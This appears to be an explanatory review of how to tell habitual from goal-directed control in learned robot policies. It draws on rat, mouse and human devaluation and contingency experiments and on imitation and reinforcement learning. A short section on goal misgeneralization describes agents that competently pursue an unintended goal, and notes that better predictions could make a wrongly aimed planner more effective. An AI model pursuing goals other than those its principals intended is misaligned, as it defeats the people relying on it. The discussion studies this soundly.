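# Distinguishing habitual from goal-directed control in learned robot policies

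## What habits, goals and robot policies are

Habitual control and goal-directed control are two ways a learned action can depend on its circumstances. Take a robot that fetches a cup from the same shelf every day. It starts from a charging dock two metres in front of the shelf's left end, where the cup stands, and after training it brings the cup back every time. At least three controllers could produce this record. Under response control, the robot repeats a movement, driving forward two metres, extending its arm and closing its gripper. Under place control, it goes to the left end of the shelf by whatever route leads there. Under object control, it goes to the cup, wherever the camera shows it. As long as the dock, shelf and cup stay where they are, all three controllers produce the same path, grasp and success rate, so an observer could not tell which one the robot has even after watching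 a thousand more successful days.

Moving something does.

| What moves | Response control | Place control | Object control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gets the cup | Gets the cup | Gets the cup |
| Dock, one metre right | Misses, one metre right of the cup | Gets the cup | Gets the cup |
| Cup, half a metre right | Closes on air at the left end | Closes on air at the left end | Gets the cup |
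| Both | Misses, half a metre right of the cup | Closes on air at the left end | Gets the cup |

The last row separates all three in a single trial, but only because the two shifts differ. If the dock and the cup had both moved one metre, a robot under response control would have picked up the cup by luck.

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995) made the same point about animals in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. Evolution fits an animal's behaviour to its natural situation, so behaviour there looks rational even when no belief or desire produces it. Only unusual situations can distinguish such behaviour from behaviour that beliefs and desires do produce. Training fits a robot to its training conditions in much the same way.

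### Hull, Tolman and the self-maintaining robot

Learning theorists argued over this ambiguity for much of the twentieth century. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull explained what animals do by links between stimuli and responses. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) summarises his theory, in which the likelihood of a response depends on a drive such as hunger and on habit strength, which grows each time the response follows the stimulus and reduces the drive. After enough repetitions, the stimulus triggers the response automatically, even when the drive is low. Hull distrusted words like "purpose" and "expectation" because he thought they came from people reading their own thoughts and feelings into animals. To guard against this, he advised his colleagues to regard the organism as "a completely self-maintaining robot", made of materials as unlike ourselves as possible.

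Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how the parts of their surroundings relate to one another, form expectations about what leads to what, and use these to get to the food. His laboratory built a cross-shaped maze to test his theory against Hull's. Goodman concludes that either place learning or response learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training, the visual surroundings and emotional arousal. The narrower question that remained was which kind of control governs a particular action after a particular course of training. The same question applies to robots. An engineer could build one on either theory, so being a machine does not show that a robot works as Hull described.

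### The two criteria for goal-directed action

An outcome is the result that an action was trained to produce, such as a food pellet for a rat or a cup in the gripper for a robot. In machine learning, a reward is the number that a training program assigns to what happens. It helps to distinguish the two because an outcome can stay the same while its worth changes. A goal-directed action depends on both the expectation that it will produce an outcome and the current worth of that outcome. A habit is an action triggered by the situation in which it was trained, regardless of its outcome's current worth.

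Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, define an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its consequences and those consequences are desirable at the moment of choice. *GOALIATH*, a theoretical paper on goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion, after earlier work by Heyes and Dickinson. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, give a version that an experimenter can apply directly. An action is goal-directed if its performance changes both when its causal relation to the outcome changes and when the value of the outcome changes.

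For the cup robot, one test would be to announce that the cup is cracked and nobody wants it, and see whether the robot stops fetching it. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. The other test, contingency degradation, would be to have a person put a cup on the table every morning whether or not the robot moves, so that fetching one no longer makes a difference. A robot could pass one test and fail the other, for instance by leaving cracked cups alone but still driving to the shelf when a cup is already on the table.

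Object control is therefore not enough to make an action goal-directed. The controller in the right-hand column of the table got the cup in every row, but it might still fail both tests by fetching a cracked cup from anywhere in the room. Its behaviour would then be a habit triggered by the sight of a cup, which adjusts to where the cup is but not to whether it is worth having. Place control can be even more rigid. A robot that goes to the left end of the shelf whether or not the cup is there, or worth having, shows a location-bound habit.

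Failing a devaluation test is weaker evidence of habit than passing one is of goal-directed control. Researchers usually infer a habit when a devalued group and a control group behave alike, which means, as Balleine and Dezfouli point out, that they are asserting a null result. Animals would produce the same result if they were confused, forgetful or unable to connect what they had learned about an outcome with what they now wanted. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, switching rats from hunger to thirst changes how they work for sugar water, but only if they have had the chance to consume sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step could wrongly conclude that the behaviour had nothing to do with desire. A goal-directed robot controller would likewise look habitual if its camera were too coarse to show the crack.

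Calling a robot's action habitual or goal-directed implies nothing about whether the robot feels or is aware of anything. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits informally as behaviours performed without the goal "in mind", and Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, define a goal as an internal representation of an outcome, but the tests measure what an action depends on. A robot's reach is a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of what the outcome is worth.

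### How a robot gets its policy

A policy is the learned rule that maps an agent's observations and any instructions to its next action. Some robots also have a planner, or a world model that predicts how the surroundings will change as the robot acts. A policy can act without either, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. A robot can therefore be quite competent without a separate component that predicts the effects of its actions.

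Most current robot policies learn by imitation. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and the system records the camera images and the robot's movements. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes learning from these recordings as predicting the next actions from the current observation. The training program adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recorded data, where π is the policy, a the demonstrated sequence of actions, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. *RL²-VLA* (2026) sets out this objective. It makes the demonstrator's movements probable in the situations where the demonstrator made them, but it does not include whether the cup ends up in the gripper. If every demonstration started at the same dock and ended at the left end of the shelf, response, place and object control would all fit the data equally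 well, and the objective would give no reason to prefer one. The objective can also favour the wrong cue, since policies trained on long observation histories can come to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

Reinforcement learning trains the robot on a score instead of the demonstrator's movements. As the robot tries things, the program assigns a reward r at each step, and training raises the expected return, the sum of γ^(t−1)·r_t over the steps t of an attempt. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The reward can depend on the outcome, such as whether the cup ends up in the gripper, but it affects the policy by changing its weights during training. A frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, learns nothing from reward, and nothing guarantees that its weights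 record what the reward was for. From a fixed dock, response control earns as much reward as object control. In practice, learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning are often used one after the other. Kadam and Parsa describe supervised fine-tuning as the default way to adapt a policy to a particular robot, with reinforcement learning from deployment as a newer addition. One such method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, and gives the policy a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. In tests, robots trained with RECAP folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. On the hardest of these jobs, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work the robots did in the same time and cut their failure rate by about half.

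The later robot experiments use vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in images from one or more cameras, a written instruction such as "pick up the cup", and usually the robot's own state, for example its joint angles and gripper opening. It outputs movements, and most recent models for robot arms output a chunk of future actions rather than one at a time. The small open model SmolVLA produces 50 actions per chunk, each made of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper, as specified in *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026). In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out a whole chunk before it queries the model again, so it can't respond to a cup that moves in the meantime until the next query. Developers build VLAs on models already trained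 on web images and text, in the hope that knowledge of what a cup is will carry over to picking one up. The resulting policy does not necessarily use that knowledge. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects in simulated scenes and found arms reaching for the old positions. Some robot systems now work differently. Kadam and Parsa report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Hydrogen, general models introduced in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and writing and running code.

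### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning also has a computational version of the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward has followed each action in each situation, and favours actions with high estimates. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares this store to a look-up table. The cup robot's table might contain the entry "at the dock, go to the left end: 0.95". The entry doesn't refer to a cup, so if the cup cracks overnight, the value stays at 0.95 until the robot makes the trip and collects less reward than usual.

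A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and uses both to work out the best action when it has to choose. Once it registers that a cracked cup is worth nothing, it can change its choice before the next trip. Dolan and Dayan describe this as a search through a branching tree of possible futures, which soon becomes too large to search in full. The model-free learner avoids this search by relying on memory, but is less flexible as a result.

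Dolan and Dayan place the two methods at opposite ends of a spectrum, associating model-based methods with goal-directed control and model-free methods with habit. This match is only approximate. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a journal editorial, explains that in both model-free learning and classic habit theory, responses depend on past rewards, not present aims. But a model-free learner ranks actions by stored value, while Hull's stimulus-response link contains no estimate of an action's value.

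A VLA trained purely by imitation fits neither description well. Its robot training involved no reward, so it has no stored reward values. Explicit prediction is also rare. Of the 22 models that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail, two predict future observations. Such a policy most resembles a stimulus-response link in form, with an entire camera image and an English sentence as the stimulus. But that stimulus can include the cup's new position, and even the fact that the cup is cracked. The policy's training method and architecture therefore don't determine whether it would pass the tests for goal-directed action.

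### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. It differs from a loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place.

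The habit question matters here because "pursue a goal" can mean very little. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well. It explicitly does not require an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. By that standard, a robot that steers around the chairs in a rearranged kitchen and closes its gripper on air at the left end of the shelf can count as having the goal of reaching the left end. The criteria from animal psychology are stricter, since they test whether the robot would stop making the trip if reaching that spot became worthless, or if the trip no longer made a difference.

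Whether a robot's behavior is habitual or goal-directed affects what to expect from it next. If the policy plans towards the wrong goal, better predictions of what its actions lead to could make matters worse, because it would pursue that goal more competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this danger for model-based policies. A habit tied to a location involves no plan that better predictions could improve.

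## Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists developed outcome devaluation, the test behind the cracked cup example, using hungry rats that pressed a lever for food. The experimenter trains a rat to press the lever, makes the food worthless to the rat away from the lever, then returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any food. If the rat presses less than a similar rat that still wants the food, its pressing depended on the food's value.

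### The steps of the experiment

Experimenters train the rats in a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. At first, every press delivers a pellet. Most experimenters then switch to a schedule in which only some presses do. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable wait, perhaps 30 seconds on average, and the next press delivers it. On a ratio schedule, a pellet follows an unpredictable number of presses, so pressing faster produces more pellets.

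Experimenters commonly make the food worthless in one of two ways. In one, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few pairings, it refuses the pellets. In the other, the rat eats as much of the food as it likes just before the test. Satiety wears off, so the experimenter can test the same animal another day with a different food. Either way, the lever has to be out of reach during this step. A rat that fell ill while pressing might come to avoid the lever itself, and its pressing would then drop even if it had never learned that pressing produced pellets.

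The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing delivers no pellets. If pressing still delivered them, a rat acting purely out of habit would receive food that now disgusted it, and a few such experiences could weaken the habit within minutes. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the rat pressed less because it anticipated the unpleasant food. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on its memories that pressing produced them and that they are now unpleasant. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives this as the reason for withholding the food.

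In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to a taste region of the cortex learned to press levers and pull chains just as well as rats without the damage. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation only in an extinction test, when no food was delivered, probably because a rat with the food in its mouth doesn't need to remember what the food is worth.

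The experiment also needs a control group, because almost any rat presses less once the lever stops delivering pellets, and lithium might leave a rat generally unwell or wary. In the standard design, which Bouton sets out, the control rats therefore receive the same pellets and the same lithium but on separate days, so they get sick without connecting the sickness to the pellets. Researchers then compare how much the two groups press during the test, rather than relying on the drop from training to test.

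Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used an even closer control. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing and received another whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other an aversion to the free food. All the rats had eaten both foods and learned to dislike one, so the groups differed only in which food they disliked.

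In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less in the extinction test. Hull's theory has trouble explaining this result, because if food had merely strengthened a link between the chamber and pressing, the link should have been equally strong in both groups. The rats must have stored something about which food they got by pressing. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the control group could not explain the difference in pressing.

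### Whether the rat knows that the food is bad

After a single bout of illness, a rat links the food it ate with sickness, but it may also need to taste the food again and find it disgusting before it works less to get it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a dispute over whether this second taste is necessary. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, lever pressing fell only in rats that had tasted the sugar solution again. Robert Rescorla, however, found a drop without a second taste when rats could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another.

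Balleine and colleagues suspected that whether devaluation reduced an action depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats received lithium immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. When tested without any reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but performed the first action just as much.

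In a second experiment, all the rats received lithium straight after training, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Those rats performed the earlier action less in the extinction test. The action had seemed insensitive to devaluation because the rats lacked knowledge about the sugar, much like the rats switched from hunger to thirst in Heyes and Dickinson's example. An experimenter who looked only at that action might have called it a habit.

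### Moderate and extended training

The year after his paper with Dickinson, Adams reported that the amount of training could change the result. Rats that had only recently learned to press for food pressed less after the food became associated with illness, but rats that had trained long after mastering the task kept pressing (summarised in Smith and Graybiel, 2014, *Investigating habits*). This overtraining effect is the main reason psychologists think that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

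The number of rewarded presses needed to form a habit varies. In an ordinary lever-pressing task, according to Bouton, about 360 can be enough. But when his laboratory rewarded presses only during a 30-second tone, rats still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Many of those tones had ended without a pellet. In another experiment, one group could earn a pellet during every tone and another during only half of them, but both groups had the same total number of rewarded presses. Only the first group developed a habit. Bouton suggests that once the reward becomes predictable, animals pay less attention to what they are doing and habits form.

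Smith and Graybiel note that interval schedules can produce habits even without extended training. This may explain an awkward 1980 result of Adams's, which Nelson describes. The rats had only five days of training, one with every press rewarded and four with 30-minute sessions on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. Devaluation did not reduce their pressing in extinction, but it did once pellets were available again, so the aversion had taken hold.

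In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) reproduced the overtraining effect under tighter physical control. They held each mouse's head still, so that later experiments could record the same brain cells over many days, and placed two levers within reach of its forelimbs. One lever delivered a drop of chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured liquid food and the other did nothing. Once the mice had learned to press, they all spent a day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds. One group then trained on a 30-second schedule for two days and the other for seven.

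Before each test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one test day it drank the flavour it had worked for, and on the other a flavour that it knew but had never earned. It could then press the levers for ten minutes, but earned no reward. Of the 27 mice, those with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Those with seven days of training pressed about equally on both test days. A mouse that couldn't tell chocolate from vanilla would also have pressed equally, so the experimenters let eight other mice drink their fill of one flavour and then choose between the two. These mice drank more of the other flavour.

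That check does not show whether satiety had worked on the overtrained mice. A second experiment, with 39 mice, helps to answer this. The researchers temporarily quietened the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits. Overtrained mice with this region quietened pressed less for the devalued flavour, while overtrained controls did not. So seven days of training had not made satiety ineffective or erased what the mice knew about the reward. Bouton reaches a similar view from experiments on behaviour alone, in which unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings could make habitual pressing goal-directed again.

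### Two levers, two foods and the devaluation index

Another version of the experiment gives each animal two actions with different outcomes. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* (2022), Ma, Huang and colleagues used it to study how alcohol affects flexible behaviour. For half of their rats, the left lever produced food pellets and the right lever sugar solution, and for the others it was the reverse. After ten days of training, each rat had an hour of free access to one of the foods, then a ten-minute test with both levers and no rewards. The next day it filled up on the other food and took the same test.

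Each rat now serves as its own control. If it is tired, ill or simply full, it should press both levers less. Only a rat that remembers which lever produced which food, and no longer wants one of them, has a reason to prefer the other lever. Ma and colleagues measured this preference with a devaluation index:

index = (valued presses − devalued presses) / (valued presses + devalued presses)

Suppose a rat eats its fill of pellets, then presses the sugar lever 60 times and the pellet lever 20 times. Its index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20), or 0.5. The table compares it with three other imaginary rats.

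| Presses on the valued lever | Presses on the devalued lever | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

An index of 1 means that the rat never pressed the devalued lever, and 0 means that it showed no preference. Dividing by the total lets an experimenter compare energetic rats with sluggish ones, but it hides how much evidence there is. The last rat in the table gets the same score as the first from only four presses, so the raw counts should always accompany the index. Some laboratories define the index differently. Manusky and colleagues divided devalued presses by the total, so 0.5 on their scale means no sensitivity. A score of x on their scale corresponds to 1 − 2x on the one above.

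An index near zero can have causes other than habit. In the first round of tests, rats that had drunk alcohol for eight weeks and rats that had drunk only water both favoured the valued lever. Ma and colleagues then swapped the foods between the levers, retrained the rats for four or five days and tested them again. The water-drinking rats still favoured the valued lever, while the alcohol-drinking rats pressed both about equally. Ma and colleagues read this as a shift towards habit, but a rat that had mixed up the old and new pairings would also press both levers equally, even if it were trying to get the food it wanted.

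Having two different outcomes also seems to keep behaviour goal-directed. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) describes several experiments in which adding a second action with its own outcome was enough to restore sensitivity to devaluation. The two-food version is therefore well suited to detecting goal-directed control but not to producing habits.

### Overtraining in people

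For years, the evidence that practice alone creates habits in people came from a single experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to get a similar result and failed each time, as they report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

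In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two training trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shock equipment from one wrist. On average, participants reduced their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 per cent, and to the other signal by only 2 per cent. The amount of training made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 72 people learned to avoid an unpleasant noise over 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal. They reduced their unnecessary responses by 79 per cent on average, and if anything the group with 96 trials adjusted better than the group with 48.

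The third experiment put 43 people under time pressure. They earned coins by responding to symbols, some of which they had seen 160 times and others 32 times. In the test, some coins lost them points, and a new symbol appeared every two seconds. Extra practice did not increase mistaken responses for those coins. The last two experiments used Tricomi's own task, and longer training had no detectable effect in them either.

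Overtraining may still produce habits in people despite these failures. Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with a daily routine, and the statistical evidence against an effect in the shock experiment was weak. People can also use what the experimenter tells them to override a habit. In other experiments, participants showed habitual responses when they had to answer quickly, but the same people adjusted when they had more time. But the five failures do undermine the assumption that a well-practised response must have become a habit. They also led de Wit and colleagues to reconsider work on patients with compulsive disorders. These patients may fail to adjust to devaluation because their goal-directed control is weak, rather than because their habits are unusually strong.

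### When devaluation only partly works

Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, again found that longer training made no difference, but most participants in both groups barely adjusted their responses. Both teams suggested that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed that many participants still wanted the snack. Someone who has just eaten a lot of crisps may be happy to earn more for later, especially if they don't have to eat them now.

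To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. Participants pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount. One group completed two blocks of training in a day, and the other completed twelve over three days. Participants then learned from a message that one of the prizes would reduce their earnings from then on, so they had no reason to stockpile it. The other prize kept its full value.

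Most people now adjusted to the change. A statistical analysis classified 71 of the 107 participants as clearly sensitive to it and 36 as less so, though even most of the 36 reduced their responses somewhat. Extra training did not produce more habits. Of the 52 people trained for three days, 40 were clearly sensitive, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day. The longer-trained participants may have understood the task better.

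After the announcement, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also asked everyone how pleasant they found each prize. People who still rated the devalued prize relatively highly tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the fall in a snack's appeal and the change in behaviour. A fall in hunger did not predict who would adjust.

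These correlations are modest, and the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind them. Weak devaluation probably accounts for some of the apparent habits in the earlier experiments, but not necessarily all of them. Both earlier teams had shown that the snack became less appealing on average. But an average can fall a long way while some individuals like the food as much as before, and those individuals are the most likely to look habitual. Anyone who wants to call a particular person, rat or robot habitual therefore needs to check that devaluation worked for that individual.

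### Testing for control by the stimulus

All the tests so far identify a habit when an expected effect does not occur. Turner and Balleine looked for positive evidence that a stimulus was controlling the action. They trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals. One signal combined a steady light with background noise, and the other combined a flashing light with clicks. Each signal lasted two minutes, during which only one lever delivered food. Both levers delivered the same sugar pellets, so there was no second outcome to keep the rats goal-directed.

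Half of the rats then learned to associate the pellets with illness. In the extinction test, they pressed about as much as the rats that still liked pellets, and both groups mostly chose the correct lever for each signal. Confusion or forgetting could explain why the rats kept pressing, but not why they chose the correct lever. When the experimenters made pellets available again, both groups pressed at similar rates in the minutes before the first pellet arrived. Once the rats encountered the food again, those with the aversion pressed less and left more of their pellets uneaten.

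Choosing the correct lever does not prove a habit, however, because a goal-directed rat would choose it too. Turner and Balleine showed this in a second experiment with 23 rats. For the last three training sessions, one signal led to pellets only half the times it appeared, while the other remained reliable. Rats with the aversion pressed the correct lever less than rats without it during the unreliable signal, but the aversion made no significant difference during the reliable one.

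This is stronger evidence for habit than a failure to stop pressing would be on its own. The same rats, with the same aversion to the pellets, adjusted their pressing under the unreliable signal but not under the other, so they knew the pellets had become unpleasant and could act on that knowledge. A failed devaluation or a general inability to adjust would have affected pressing under both signals. One weakness is that the control rats received salt water instead of lithium, so they never experienced the nausea.

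### What a pass and a fail establish

An action passes the test if it declines in extinction, compared with a proper control, after its outcome loses value. This shows that a stored expectation of the outcome and its present value influenced the behaviour. Habit may also have contributed, since a rat that cuts its pressing by half may still be pressing partly out of habit. Passing the test also doesn't establish what the rat had linked to the outcome. Balleine and colleagues think that actions performed just before food arrives depend partly on how attractive the surrounding cues are. Making the food unpleasant could make those cues less attractive and so reduce the action, even if the rat had not learned that the action produces the food. Changing the link between the action and the food tests for that knowledge more directly.

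If the action does not decline after devaluation, the experimenter needs more evidence before calling it a habit. The experimenter must also show that that particular rat no longer wants the outcome, has had the chance to discover its new value, and can still tell the relevant situations apart. A test with the outcome restored helps show that the rat no longer wants it, and correct choices between signals help show that the rat can tell the situations apart.

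A rat may keep pressing the lever after devaluation because the experimenter devalued the wrong thing. Turner and Balleine point out that illness gives a rat an aversion to the taste of a pellet, but the rat may be pressing because pellets relieve hunger. If so, its continued pressing would be goal-directed, and the experimenter would have misidentified the goal.

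## Contingency degradation in rats

In contingency degradation, the experimenter also gives the rat food when it hasn't pressed the lever. The food is as desirable as ever, but a rat that pressed the lever to get it now has no reason to keep pressing.

### Measuring contingency

Psychologists measure contingency by ΔP, the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when the animal does not:

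ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Because a rat can press a lever at any moment, experimenters divide the session into short periods, often one second long. If the first press in any second has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, and seconds without a press produce nothing, ΔP is 0.05 − 0, or 0.05. If the experimenter then adds a 1-in-20 chance of a free pellet in every second without a press, pressing is as likely to produce a pellet as before, but ΔP falls to 0.05 − 0.05, or 0.

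A 20-minute session contains 1,200 of these seconds. The table gives the average number of pellets a rat would receive under these two arrangements and under omission, a harsher arrangement in which only seconds without a press can produce a pellet.

| Seconds with a press | Pressing pays (ΔP = 0.05) | Free pellets added (ΔP = 0) | Omission (ΔP = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 400 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
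| 800 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

With free pellets added, the rat gets about 60 pellets however often it presses. If it presses in 400 of the seconds, 20 of those pellets still follow a press, as in training. According to Hull's theory, those 20 should keep strengthening the link between the chamber and pressing.

### From one action to two

Hammond (1980) introduced this way of dividing up time in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*. He trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then added free water during seconds without a press. When water was equally likely with or without a press, the rats pressed much less, even though a press was as likely as before to produce water.

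That result has other possible explanations. Free water makes a rat less thirsty and keeps it busy drinking. It also rewards whatever the rat is doing when the water arrives, such as sniffing at the spout, and the resulting habits could replace pressing.

Balleine and Dickinson (1998), in *Goal-Directed Instrumental Action*, dealt with these problems by training each rat to perform two actions that earned different foods. They then also delivered one of the foods without requiring either action. Fullness, distraction and competing habits should reduce both actions about equally. But the rats mainly cut back on the action that earned that food, so they must have learned which action produced which food. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area, part of the prefrontal cortex, did not show this difference between the two actions.

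Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, used a two-lever version to test whether cocaine weakens goal-directed control. For 15 days, ten rats received daily injections of salt water, ten a moderate dose of cocaine and ten a high dose. About a month later, the rats learned to press one lever for chocolate pellets and another for plain grain pellets.

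In the degradation phase, each rat had two 20-minute sessions a day, one with each lever. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing that lever's pellet. One of the two flavours also arrived free in both sessions, with the same probability, in each second without a press. This removed the contingency only for the lever that earned the free flavour, because pressing it no longer made its pellet more likely.

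Pressing declined on both levers during these sessions, with no significant difference between them. Halbout and colleagues note that free food can itself stimulate pressing and so hide what a rat has learned, so they relied on five-minute tests with both levers present and no pellets. After five days of degradation, no group preferred either lever. After ten days, the high-dose rats pressed the degraded lever significantly less than the other (p = 0.02, with values below 0.05 conventionally considered significant). For the moderate-dose rats, this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), although significantly less than half of their presses were on the degraded lever. The rats that had never had cocaine showed no significant difference (p = 0.44).

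### When pressing cancels the food

A rat that keeps pressing after ordinary degradation wastes some effort but loses no food. Under omission, it also loses food. In the right-hand column of the table, a rat that presses in 400 of the 1,200 seconds loses 20 pellets, which makes it harder to attribute continued pressing to indifference.

A fall in pressing under omission is harder to interpret, because a pure habit would also weaken when no pellet immediately follows a press. The usual remedy is to add a control rat that receives pellets at the same times as the omission rat, regardless of its own behavior. If the omission rat presses less than the control rat, it has probably learned that pressing prevents food. The comparison is imperfect because some of the control rat's pellets will happen to follow a press and may maintain its habit.

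Long training seems to make rats slower to adjust to a changed contingency. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites omission experiments that Dickinson published in 1998 as part of the evidence. It also cites Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006), who found that inactivating the dorsolateral striatum made rats more sensitive to the change. Manusky and colleagues reduced activity in the same region in overtrained mice and restored their sensitivity to devaluation, so the contingency and devaluation tests agree at least in this case.

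### Payment per press and payment by time

Interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams showed this in 1983 with rats that had earned similar numbers of pellets. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats pressed less, while the interval-trained rats kept pressing.

ΔP cannot explain the difference. A rat that never presses gets nothing on either schedule, so ΔP is positive on both. It can even be higher on the interval schedule. For example, a ratio schedule might reward one press in 20 with a pellet, on average, and an interval schedule might make a pellet available after an average wait of 30 seconds. A rat that presses at random moments, r times a minute, would then earn r/20 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule and 60/(30 + 60/r) on the interval schedule.

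| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio | Pellets per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.90 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 1.94 |

When a rat presses 20 times a minute, each press has a 5 per cent chance of producing a reward on the ratio schedule and about a 9 per cent chance on the interval schedule. But doubling the press rate to 40 a minute doubles the reward rate on the ratio schedule and raises it by only about 5 per cent on the interval schedule.

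In *Actions and Habits* (1985), Anthony Dickinson argued that this relation between rates is what keeps an action goal-directed. He and Omar Perez later developed the idea into a theory with two learning systems. The first compares response and reward rates across recent stretches of time. If stretches with more presses also contain more pellets, the animal learns that pressing brings food. The second strengthens a habit whenever a reward closely follows a response. On an interval schedule, the two rates have little correlation, but many presses are still followed closely by a reward, so the second system continues to strengthen the habit.

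The same idea could explain why overtraining produces habits. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so even on a ratio schedule it rarely experiences what happens when it presses more or less. The idea could also explain why rats trained with two actions, each earning a different food, tend to remain goal-directed. While the rat is working on one lever, it gets no food from the other, so it continues to experience the relation between each action and its food.

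The effect of schedules supports Dickinson's account, but other theories can explain it too. *Habits without Values*, by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, reproduces it with a model in which repeating an action strengthens the habit, whether or not a reward follows. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (Yamada and Toda, 2023) uses a model with no separate habit system. The simulated animal always chooses a response for its reward, then takes the shortest route to that response through a network of other responses. Once many routes run through lever pressing, the animal keeps pressing on its way to other responses.

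### When degradation and devaluation disagree

A rat can pass a devaluation test without learning anything new about the lever, but in a degradation experiment it has to experience the new relation between pressing and reward before it can respond to the change. The result therefore depends on how well the rat learns as well as on whether its pressing is habitual or goal-directed. Because the test requires learning, an experimenter cannot run it unchanged on a frozen policy.

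In the 2016 experiment, the rats not given cocaine passed a devaluation test before the degradation phase, favouring the lever whose food they still wanted. Ten days of degradation then had no detectable effect on their choices. If each test were a complete measure of goal-directed control, the same rats would count as goal-directed by one and habitual by the other. Halbout and colleagues suspect that the rats were simply slow to learn. In other laboratories, the effect has sometimes taken many sessions to appear, and these rats had to keep track of two very similar kinds of pellet.

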